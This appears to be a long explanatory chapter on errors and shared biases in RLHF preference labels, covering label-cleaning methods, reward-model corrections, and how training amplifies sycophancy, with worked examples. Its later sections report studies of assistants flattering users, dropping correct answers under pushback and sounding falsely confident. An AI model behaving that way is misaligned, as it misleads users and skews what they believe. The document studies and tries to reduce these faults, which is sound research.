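In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found suspect labels without any outside models. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's own labels, each in a different order, and averaged the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses. For about 25% of the labels the average was negative, meaning the models scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had trained on those labels. A new reward model trained only on the most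 suspect fifth of the data did worse than chance on held-out comparisons, and flipping those labels improved it. GPT-4 agreed with the label in only 16% of the 500 most suspect held-out comparisons, but in 96% of the 500 least suspect.

This is good evidence that the suspect labels conflict with the rest of the data, but it does not show that they are mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the raters sincerely preferred short answers and everyone else preferred long ones. The models would learn the majority's preference, and a model trained only on the minority's labels would do worse than chance at predicting the majority's choices. Flipping the minority's labels would make that model's predictions more accurate, even though the labels correctly recorded what those raters preferred.

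A follow-up, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Removing suspect labels generally worked better than flipping them. Flipping the labels that every reward model contradicted raised the average score from 6.0 to 6.8 on Anthropic's data, but cut it from 6.3 to 3.2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. The most dependable method, removing every label that most of the models contradicted, raised the average score on all four datasets.

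These gains may not have come from removing mistakes. Yeh and Li read 50 of the comparisons that this method removed from one dataset and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Another method, which ignored the labels and kept only the 6,000 most complex prompts, did slightly better than the majority vote on two of the four datasets, as judged by GPT-4o. Yeh and Li acknowledge that there is no ground truth for whether a preference label is correct, so they could not count how many bad labels and how many good ones each method removed.

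Collecting better labels in the first place would be easier. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" button, asking raters to recheck any label that all the models contradict, and assigning extra raters to comparisons on which the models differ. Rechecking would separate mistakes from disagreements, because a rater who meant the original label could keep it.

### What random error does

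Suppose that mistakes were as likely on one comparison as on any other, so that each label had the same chance ε of being flipped. If p is the share of correct labels in favor of the better answer, the share after flips is

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a true reward gap of 2 means that 88.1% of labels favor the better answer. If 25% of labels are flipped, the share falls to 0.25 + 0.5 × 88.1% = 69.0%. A reward model trained on these labels without correcting for the flips learns the gap that fits 69.0%, which is log(0.690 / 0.310) = 0.80. The table repeats this calculation for other gaps, using the same invented error rate of 25%.

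| True gap | Labels for the better answer, no errors | Labels for the better answer, 25% flipped | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 61.6% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% | 1.10 |

The better answer still ranks higher in every row, and the order stays correct as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. But the gaps shrink, and large ones shrink most, so the reward model still distinguishes good answers from bad ones but has trouble distinguishing bad from very bad. For example, a true gap of 4 is twice a true gap of 2, but after the flips it is only 31% larger.

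A smaller gap also weakens training. In the earlier example, a policy that gave the better answer 10% of the time rose to 45.1% at an optimization pressure β of 1 and a gap of 2. With a learned gap of 0.80, it rises only to 19.9%. A developer could compensate by raising β to about 2.5, but that setting would be too low for pairs with a wider gap and too high for pairs with a narrower one.

Random error also makes each label less informative. Flipping 25% of labels at random halves the distance between 50% and the share of labels favoring an answer. Detecting this smaller difference takes about four times as many labels, because sampling error falls only with the square root of their number. The factor of four is exact only for closely matched answers, and for a gap of 2 it is about eight. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove a general version of this result,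 in which the error in the trained policy grows at most in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the label error rate. At an error rate of 10% a developer needs about 1.6 times as much data, and at 40% about 25 times as much.

If the developer knows the error rate, the shrinkage is easy to undo. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the usual loss on each label with

[(1 − ε) × loss(label) − ε × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε).

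At an error rate of 25%, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the loss on the label as given, minus 0.5 times the loss on the reverse label. Averaged over the label flips, it equals the loss on the correct label. The correction removes the bias but does not restore the lost information, so the developer still needs the extra data. In practice nobody knows the error rate, ε, and the researchers suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

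### When some labels are less reliable than others

Random error is therefore a fairly mild problem that more data can solve. But this holds only if the error rate is the same for every comparison, and raters surely make more mistakes on some than on others.

In an invented example, three answers to a tax question have different true rewards: 3 for a thorough answer, 2 for a simple one, and 0 for a poor one. Raters compare the thorough and simple answers with the poor one, but never with each other. The simple answer is easy to check, so raters make no errors about it. They choose it 88.1% of the time, and the reward model correctly learns that it is 2 points better than the poor one. The thorough answer is harder to follow, so 25% of its labels are flipped. Raters choose it 72.6% of the time instead of 95.3%, and the reward model learns that it is 0.98 points better than the poor one.

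The reward model now scores the simple answer one point above the thorough one, when it should be one point below. Yet most labels on both pairs were correct, and no rater was biased against thorough answers. More labels would make the estimated scores more precise but leave the order wrong. Correcting for the average error rate of 12.5% would increase the error, because the formula would infer that more than 100% of error-free labels favor the simple answer, and the simple answer's score would rise without limit.

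In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) show that the harm from wrong labels can depend heavily on which comparisons are mislabeled. They computed preference labels from the true reward, flipped labels on the clearest comparisons, where one robot had done much better than the other, and trained simulated robots on the result. With 6.25% of labels flipped, a running robot called HalfCheetah earned 94% as much reward as when it trained on the true reward. With 12.5% flipped it earned 84%, and with 25% flipped only 9%. Theory predicts that if the same 25% had been spread evenly over all comparisons, the order of the rewards would have stayed the same.

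### R3M: a correction for each comparison

The method that Bukharin and colleagues propose, called R3M, allows for the possibility that any single label is wrong. It adds a correction δ to the reward gap of each comparison, so that the chance of the observed label becomes

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ).

A large positive δ accounts for a label that contradicts the rewards, so the reward model does not have to distort its scores to fit that label. Without a limit, corrections could account for every label in the dataset. R3M therefore adds a penalty of λ × |δ| to the loss on each comparison. Penalizing absolute size tends to set most corrections to exactly zero and leave a few large ones, which is appropriate if most labels are right.

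Training alternates between two steps. With the reward model held fixed, the best correction for a comparison has a simple formula:

δ = the larger of 0 and log(1/λ − 1) − [r(chosen) − r(rejected)].

The reward model takes an ordinary training step with the corrections held fixed. Suppose that λ is 0.6 (an invented value), which makes log(1/λ − 1) equal to −0.41. A label that roughly fits the current scores gets no correction. If the chosen answer scores 2 points below the rejected one, the correction is 1.59, which reduces the size of the label's gradient on the scores from 0.881 to 0.6. In general, no label's gradient can be larger than λ. R3M therefore limits the effect of a suspect label without deleting or flipping it.

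In the robot experiments, R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 combinations of robot, type of error and error rate, though the two methods' results often overlapped across runs. R3M still performed poorly in the worst cases. With the clearest 25% of labels flipped, it raised HalfCheetah's return from 9% to 21% of the return achieved by training on the true reward.

The researchers also trained Llama 2 7B by DPO on two real datasets, Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's Reddit summaries, without adding any errors. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models with the starting model on 800 prompts from each dataset. R3M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on conversations and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Training once, deleting the suspect labels and training again did about as well as R3M on summaries but worse on conversations, and it took twice the computation.

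R3M applied a correction to 1.2% of the conversation labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the summary data may therefore contain more bad labels. That would be surprising, because OpenAI's closely supervised summary raters agreed with researchers more often than Anthropic's crowd workers did. The number of corrections also depends on λ, so it is a poor estimate of the number of mistakes.

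The method assumes that wrong labels are rare. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward approaches the true one as data accumulates, provided that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. The guarantee doesn't apply if a constant share, such as 10%, is wrong. The proof also uses a penalty equivalent to a λ of 1 in the formula above, which makes every correction zero. It therefore applies equally to the ordinary loss, and the evidence for the corrections comes only from the experiments.

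A more basic difficulty is that R3M identifies suspect labels by comparing each label with the reward model's scores. In the tax example, those scores are wrong, and R3M has no other evidence to use.

### CleanRM: a small set of trusted labels

A developer can't tell how noisy labels are from the labels alone. If 69% of labels favor one answer, the true reward gap between the two answers may be 0.80 with no errors, or 2 with a quarter of the labels flipped. To address this, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) estimates a separate error rate for every item, using a small set of labels assumed to be correct. A developer might obtain these from experts or by asking several raters.

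It works with judgments of single answers, such as thumbs up or down, rather than comparisons. Each answer has two error rates: μ, the chance that it gets a thumbs down if it is good, and ν, the chance that it gets a thumbs up if it is bad. The method has four steps.

1. A small neural network reads a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, and guesses μ and ν.
2. CleanRM uses the guesses to turn each label, counted as 1 for thumbs up and 0 for thumbs down, into a corrected value: (label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν). If μ is 0.3 and ν is 0.1 (invented rates), a thumbs up becomes 1.5 and a thumbs down becomes −0.17. These values look strange, but they average out correctly. A good answer gets a thumbs up 70% of the time, and 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1. For a bad answer the average is 0.
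3. CleanRM compares the corrected labels with the trusted ones by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one collection of items to another. Matching two items costs more if their texts differ in meaning or their labels differ. The network adjusts its guesses to make the total cost as small as possible, so noisy items end up with corrected labels like those of trusted items that resemble them.
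4. The reward model trains on the noisy labels with a corrected loss. For a thumbs up, this is [(1 − ν) × loss(up) − μ × loss(down)] / (1 − μ − ν), and the formula for a thumbs down mirrors it. If μ and ν are equal and the same for every item, it becomes Chowdhury and colleagues' formula.

Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels as the trusted set and corrupted the rest at rates that varied from item to item. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative R² means the model does worse than always guessing the average.

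| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM's loss with one error rate for all items | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best of 20 earlier methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The row for a single error rate is the most informative, because that method uses the same corrected loss as CleanRM without accounting for differences between items, and it loses most of the benefit. CleanRM also produced a safer policy. Qwen3-8B gave safe responses to 79% of the attacks in the HarmBench test when trained against CleanRM's rewards, compared with 67% when trained against an uncorrected reward model.

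However, the errors in these experiments were simulated. The researchers flipped labels based on another reward model's predictions, so the error rates followed a pattern that a similar network had a good chance of learning. Real raters may be less predictable. The theory also requires trusted examples of both good and bad answers close to every noisy item. That is hard to guarantee for unusual prompts, where raters may make the most mistakes. The researchers leave it to future work to extend the method to comparisons, which most reward models train on.

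CleanRM also assumes that every item has one true label. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two replies to a person who needs support, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They say that both are appropriate and that neither quality is always more important, but they stipulate that the true preference is for practical help and treat a vote for empathy as an error. This is a disagreement rather than a mistake, and CleanRM would settle it in favor of whoever labeled the trusted set.

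### What averaging does to a divided population

An ordinary reward model merges all raters into one imaginary rater, though it doesn't treat the minority's labels as mistakes. If half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the learned difference in reward between the answers is 0, just as it would be if no rater had a preference.

The merged preference can even favor the wrong response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of users prefer a direct answer over a follow-up question, with a reward gap of 2. The other 40% prefer the question, with a gap of 6, because direct answers usually miss what they need. Labels from a random mix of these users favor the direct answer 52.9% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.12 in its favor. But the average of the users' gaps is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, which favors the question. If strength of preference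 can be compared between people (a big assumption), the reward model favors the response that is worse on average.

This happens because a label records which answer a person prefers, and once a preference is strong enough to decide nearly every choice, making it stronger barely changes the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such mixed data amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

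Optimization then widens the small lead. A policy that starts by giving each response half the time will give the direct answer 76% of the time at a β of 10. As β rises further, the 40% who wanted a question will hardly ever get one.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

One way to preserve disagreement is to predict the whole range of scores that people would give an answer. *Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September 2026 by Wang, He and colleagues at Tsinghua University, describes such a method. It borrows a technique from image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears, but it produces a score instead of a picture.

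During training, the researchers add random noise to a human score, and a small network learns to estimate that noise using a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and refines it into a score in ten steps. It repeats this from different starting noise to produce 32 scores. If people tend to give a certain kind of answer either a 1 or a 4, the scores should cluster around 1 and 4. A conventional reward model trained on the same ratings would predict a score that nobody gave, such as 2.5.

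Divided opinions of this kind are common. In a dataset where several people rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, the ratings were at least two points apart for 43% of answers, and 24% of answers received both low and high ratings. In a set of repeated comparisons, raters favored opposite answers overall in 46% of cases but were unanimous about harmlessness in 87%.

The diffusion model captures some of this disagreement. Its predicted distributions of helpfulness scores were about 22% closer to the human distributions than a single predicted score was, measured by how far the scores would have to move to match. Its predictions split into separate clusters for 63% of the answers that had received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings were at most one point apart, so a split prediction is only weak evidence of real disagreement.

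The method also cannot tell disagreement from error. Raters were almost as divided on correctness as on helpfulness, and they gave 42% of answers correctness scores at least two points apart. Some may have weighed small errors differently, but others must have been wrong about the facts. The diffusion model reproduces both kinds of division in the same way.

Another problem is that preference labels contain no scores to learn from. The researchers therefore invent two scores for each pair, always 1 apart, and add the usual Bradley-Terry loss. As a result, a pair that everyone agrees on starts with the same gap as one that is nearly a tie.

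The extra information is useful when a system may decline to judge. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, the model picked the better answer 80.8% of the time. When it skipped the 30% of comparisons on which its two sets of scores overlapped most, its accuracy on the rest rose to 88.1%. A developer could send the skipped cases to more raters.

Training a policy requires a single score, however, so by default the researchers take the mean of the 32 scores. Policies trained this way scored 74.8 on a conversation test called MT-Bench, slightly better than the 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained against two conventional reward models. When choosing among several answers, the researchers also tried subtracting 0.4 times the standard deviation from the mean to penalize answers that divide people, which improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If the predicted scores reflected how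 strongly people felt, the mean would favor the follow-up question in the example above, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit favors the direct answer. A developer who would rather satisfy the larger group would need a different rule, and the ratings do not determine which rule is right.

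## Biases that raters share

A shared bias is a tendency among many raters to favor answers for a feature that does not make them better, such as length. It can cause a reward model to rank a worse answer above a better one. Random mistakes narrow the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, but with enough labels the model usually still ranks the better one first.

Suppose that raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time (an invented figure). The true reward gap is 0, but the gap that fits these labels is log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about ±0.39, so the reward model may or may not pick up the bias. With 10,000 labels, the margin is about ±0.04, and the model will almost certainly learn to prefer longer answers. More data gives a better estimate of what raters choose, but it doesn't correct a bias they share.

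The usual checks don't help much against biases that raters share. Cleaning methods that treat wrong labels as rare outliers miss the biased labels, which are consistent with the rest. If the held-out comparisons come from the same raters, a reward model that has learned their bias will score better on them than one that hasn't.

### Length and confident tone

The oldest example is a preference for longer answers. In the 2020 summarization study, length explained about a third of the feedback-trained model's lead over the imitation-trained one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that human raters were consistently but only slightly more likely to choose longer answers, while polite phrases were almost equally common in chosen and rejected answers. These correlations can't show how much of the preference is bias, because longer answers often contain more information.

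In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length separately from that of correctness. They had a language model write a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of grade-school math problems, both averaging under 200 words. The model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores solutions by their correctness should prefer the correct one equally often at both lengths.

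None of the five reward models tested judged solutions by correctness regardless of length. An older model did no better than chance when the correct and incorrect solutions were of similar length, but usually chose the correct one once it was padded. Several newer models penalized padding, so a short wrong solution could beat a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

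Fein and colleagues also tested tone by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained against such a reward would learn to sound certain even when it had no good reason to be.

A reward model's biases are only indirect evidence of its raters' biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for such biases in the data used to train widely used reward models, and concludes that RLHF can magnify subtle patterns in that data. Raters don't always prefer confident answers, though. InstructGPT's raters apparently rewarded hedging because their instructions told them to value humility. A shared bias can come from the instructions as easily as from human nature, and when it comes from the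 instructions, the developer can fix it by rewriting them.

### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) was the first large study of raters' preference for agreement. It began by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that all of them were sycophantic. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text if the user claimed to have written it or to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

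All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy, and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the full text.

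Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the strongest. The effect was small in absolute terms, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness and did not choose flattery over truth in general, but when two answers were otherwise alike, they were more likely to choose the one that agreed with the user.

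Sharma and colleagues then tested cases where agreeing with the user meant endorsing a falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They made the agreeing answer as persuasive as they could by picking the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the reward model still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

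Five crowd workers without internet access judged each of the same pairs. They mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users in the prompts, so their own feelings were not at stake. Some probably just found the false answer convincing, which has the same effect on the reward as a preference for flattery.

The effect of training on sycophancy was less clear. Using the Claude 2 reward model to choose among answers made the model less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer or repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, it repeated the user's mistake more often and gave biased feedback more often. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and imitation must have contributed.

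### How large the preference is

The regression did not separate sycophancy from agreeing with someone who is right, which is good behavior. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in three datasets of human comparisons. A language model judged whether each claim by a user was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test examples.

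The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer. The gap is the share of comparisons in which they preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | Anthropic's conversations | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Crowd workers in the role of the user | Users of a public website | Raters in five countries |
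| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is weak, and in Anthropic's data it is largest where agreement is often appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this undermines the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn it from them. They still think it possible that when most users in a dataset are right, raters reward agreement for good reasons, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general.

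Chatbot Arena is the exception, because its users strongly preferred answers that took their side when they made invalid claims about morals or relationships. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes experiments with consistent results, in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and placed more trust in the models that gave them. Users' thumbs-up ratings also helped to make GPT-4o flatter people after an update in April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew.

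The preference is therefore real but uneven, and usually small. Whether a small preference matters depends on what training does with it.

### A small bias, worked through

In this invented example, a user states a false belief, and the policy can either correct it or agree. The correct answer is better by a reward gap of 1, so careful raters choose it 73.1% of the time. But 40% of the raters have a weakness for agreement and choose the agreeable answer 90% of the time. The correct answer now wins

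0.6 × 73.1% + 0.4 × 10% = 47.9%

of comparisons. The gap that fits this is log(0.479 / 0.521), or about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favors agreement.

Most of the raters were careful, but the others preferred the agreeable answer more strongly than the careful raters preferred the correct one. Once the biased group exceeds about 37% of raters, the learned reward favors the agreeable answer. Taking the majority vote of three raters on each pair strengthens this bias, because the majority picks the agreeable answer 53.2% of the time, and the gap in learned reward grows from 0.09 to 0.13. The same procedure improved the labels in the summarization study, where most of the errors were random.

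Suppose the policy agrees with the user 30% of the time before training. The table shows how often it agrees afterward, under the ideal solution.

| Optimization pressure β | No biased raters | 30% biased | 40% biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 27% | 32% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 7% | 50% |
| 30 | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 85% |

In the last column, the bias is barely visible at a β of 1, and a developer who tested the policy at that point might see nothing wrong. At a β of 30, the same reward produces a policy that agrees with the false belief most of the time. Raising the share of biased raters from 30% to 40% (the last two columns) changes the learned reward by only 0.25, but under strong training sycophancy goes from nearly absent to the norm.

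### The covariance theorem

Real policies have far more than two answers to choose from, with a range of rewards for each kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens in general. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. They prove that under the ideal solution, training changes the share of agreeing answers by exactly

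Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / Z,

where the starting policy supplies the answers and Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over them. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to get more weight than others. Training then makes the policy more sycophantic, and if the covariance is negative it makes the policy less so.

Since A is either 0 or 1, the formula can also take the form

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

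Here p is the share of agreeing answers before training, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among corrections. In the invented example with β = 10, p is 0.3, m₁ is 2.35, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.41. The share of agreeing answers rises by 0.20, from 30% to 50%, as in the table.

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the policy almost never agrees with the false belief at the start. A biased reward therefore has little to amplify when the model is confident about a fact, and is most dangerous when the model is uncertain.

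Under weak pressure, only average rewards matter, so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong pressure, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, which may be corrections even when agreeing answers have the higher average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while corrections have a reward of 0, except for an excellent tenth with a reward of 2. From a start of 30%, the policy agrees 42% of the time at a β of 1 but only 17% at a β of 3, because the excellent corrections then carry most of the weight. With the roles reversed, sycophancy could fall at first and then rise as a few very appealing sycophantic answers came to dominate.

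Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule but uses an answer's rank among the policy's own answers instead of its exponential weight. This may be why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects, since the same reward model can favor agreement on some prompts and in some forms but not others.

### When biased choices tilt the reward

The theorem takes the reward as given. To trace it back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a statistic that depends only on mixed pairs, meaning comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. Comparisons within one kind can't show whether raters favor the other. If P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, the mixed-pair bias is

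B = the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs.

Each term is the reward gap that would produce those choices in the Bradley-Terry model. If the model describes raters correctly and there is unlimited data, B equals the average learned reward of agreeing answers minus the average for corrections. Weak optimization will therefore increase sycophancy if B is positive.

B can be negative even when raters choose agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are pleasant and beat any correction 60% of the time, while one in ten is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54.1% of mixed pairs. The pleasant answers each contribute log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 to the average and the fawning ones −4.60, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, and the learned reward favors correction on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this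 can happen with any majority below 100%, although a large majority requires extremely lopsided losses.

The negative average in the example shouldn't reassure a developer much, because it comes entirely from the fawning answers, which training quickly eliminates. The pleasant answers remain, and each of them scores higher than a correction. When the same numbers are put into the covariance formula, sycophancy falls only while β is below about 0.1. It starts at 30% and reaches 37% at a β of 1 and 96% at a β of 10. B gives the direction of the first small step of training, so a developer who trains hard also has to look at the highest-scoring answers.

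B can also have the wrong sign if raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the learned reward favors correction by 0.07. They prove that B has the right sign if it is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

They suggest that raters may favor agreement because an agreeing answer feels more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's false belief. They conjecture that if the second reason is important, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The Chatbot Arena figures for invalid moral claims fit this, since those users were judging answers to their own messages, but over all claims the gap was slightly larger among Anthropic's crowd workers. The datasets also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a real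 test.

### What reward models favor in practice

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement with the user. They used questions from Sharma's study in which the user also makes a wrong suggestion or asks "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

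Answers that corrected the user had the higher average score on most prompts, but answers that agreed with the user scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. The share where agreement scored higher was similar for all three reward models, and slightly larger when the user challenged a previous answer than when the user suggested an answer.

They next checked whether the tilt predicts behavior. They split the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher, then used the reward model to pick the best of N answers from a separate model. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. The separate model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

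The best-of-N result is partly expected, because the same reward model both measured the tilt and picked the answers. But it does show that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's, which a developer would need in order to use it as a warning. The 30% to 40% figure is rougher, because the two instructions may have produced answers that differ in tone or length as well as in agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for this. Their prompts also include the question "What is your favorite color?", which has no clearly wrong answer for a user to suggest.

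The reward models were small and fairly old, but newer ones have the same problem. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each of their five reward models answered correctly when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to favoring a wrong answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. The models with the lowest and second-highest rates were recent.

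### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They ask for the policy that stays as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, without being more sycophantic than the starting policy. They prove that there is exactly one, and that the penalty which produces it is

λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀).

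In the worked example the penalty comes to 0.09, which exactly cancels the learned preference for agreement. The policy then agrees 30% of the time at any β, which is much better than 85% but no better than before training. The penalty stops the bias from growing but can't reduce it, whereas training with careful raters alone would have lowered the figure to 14% even at a β of 1.

Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so a developer would use a single value for all of them. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

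The weak point is the agreement detector, which has to recognize when an answer endorses the user's view. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a neutral answer is hard to tell from a soft endorsement. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so the method also needs a way to determine whether the user is wrong. Training then favors agreeing answers that the detector misses. If the detector misses one in five agreeing answers, those missed answers make up 6% of the starting policy's output. After training with the penalty of 0.09 and a β of 30, they make up 45%, and the policy agrees with the user 59% of the time.

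Fein and colleagues tried instead to remove the bias from inside the reward model. They found the direction in its internal representation that separates, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and deleted that component before the model computed its score. This substantially reduced the biases of length and tone and hardly affected accuracy on a general benchmark, which fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction. The method failed for the bias toward agreeing with users, because corrections that made the models reward agreement less when users were wrong also made them reward it less when users were right, or did other damage.

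A penalty that reduces one bias can make other problems worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely reason is that hedges add length and reward models already score them lower, so the model drops them first.

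Sycophancy did not change significantly in that experiment, but it may be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues studied how eight models answered people who described a personal conflict and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Penalizing either length or sycophancy might therefore increase the other. To catch this, a developer has to measure several biases in the trained policy, not just the penalized one.

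### Working conditions as a source of bias

The biases described so far come from the raters themselves or from their instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that working conditions could also cause bias. Raters who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide, under time pressure and with little support, may come to judge answers differently. The researchers call a lasting change of this kind a rater state shift. They predict that raters under strain will favor answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort over ones that ask questions or suggest help. This preference differs from sycophancy because a comforting answer need not endorse the user's beliefs.

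If a fraction f of labels come from raters in such a state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, that answer's overall share of labels rises by f × δ. For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47. The learned reward gap is then 0.12, which more than triples the odds of the comforting answer when β is 10.

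Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal this shift. On the evenly split pair, two randomly chosen raters agree 50% of the time before the shift and 50.2% after it. A strong shift affecting all raters would raise agreement, as other shared biases do.

Raters who share a workplace also provide less information than the same number of independent raters, because their judgments are correlated. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters' judgments within a group is 0.1. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the bias harder to measure but does not cause it, since the bias would be the same size if every rater were independent.

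The arithmetic is sound, but the values of f, δ and the correlation are assumptions, and there is no direct evidence that the shift happens. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely on reports about content moderators and safety labelers, whose work has often involved disturbing material, heavy quotas and little psychological support. Psychologists have also found that people use their current mood as a cue when they judge things. Nobody has shown that the raters who compare chatbot answers work under the same strain, or that strain changes which answers they choose.

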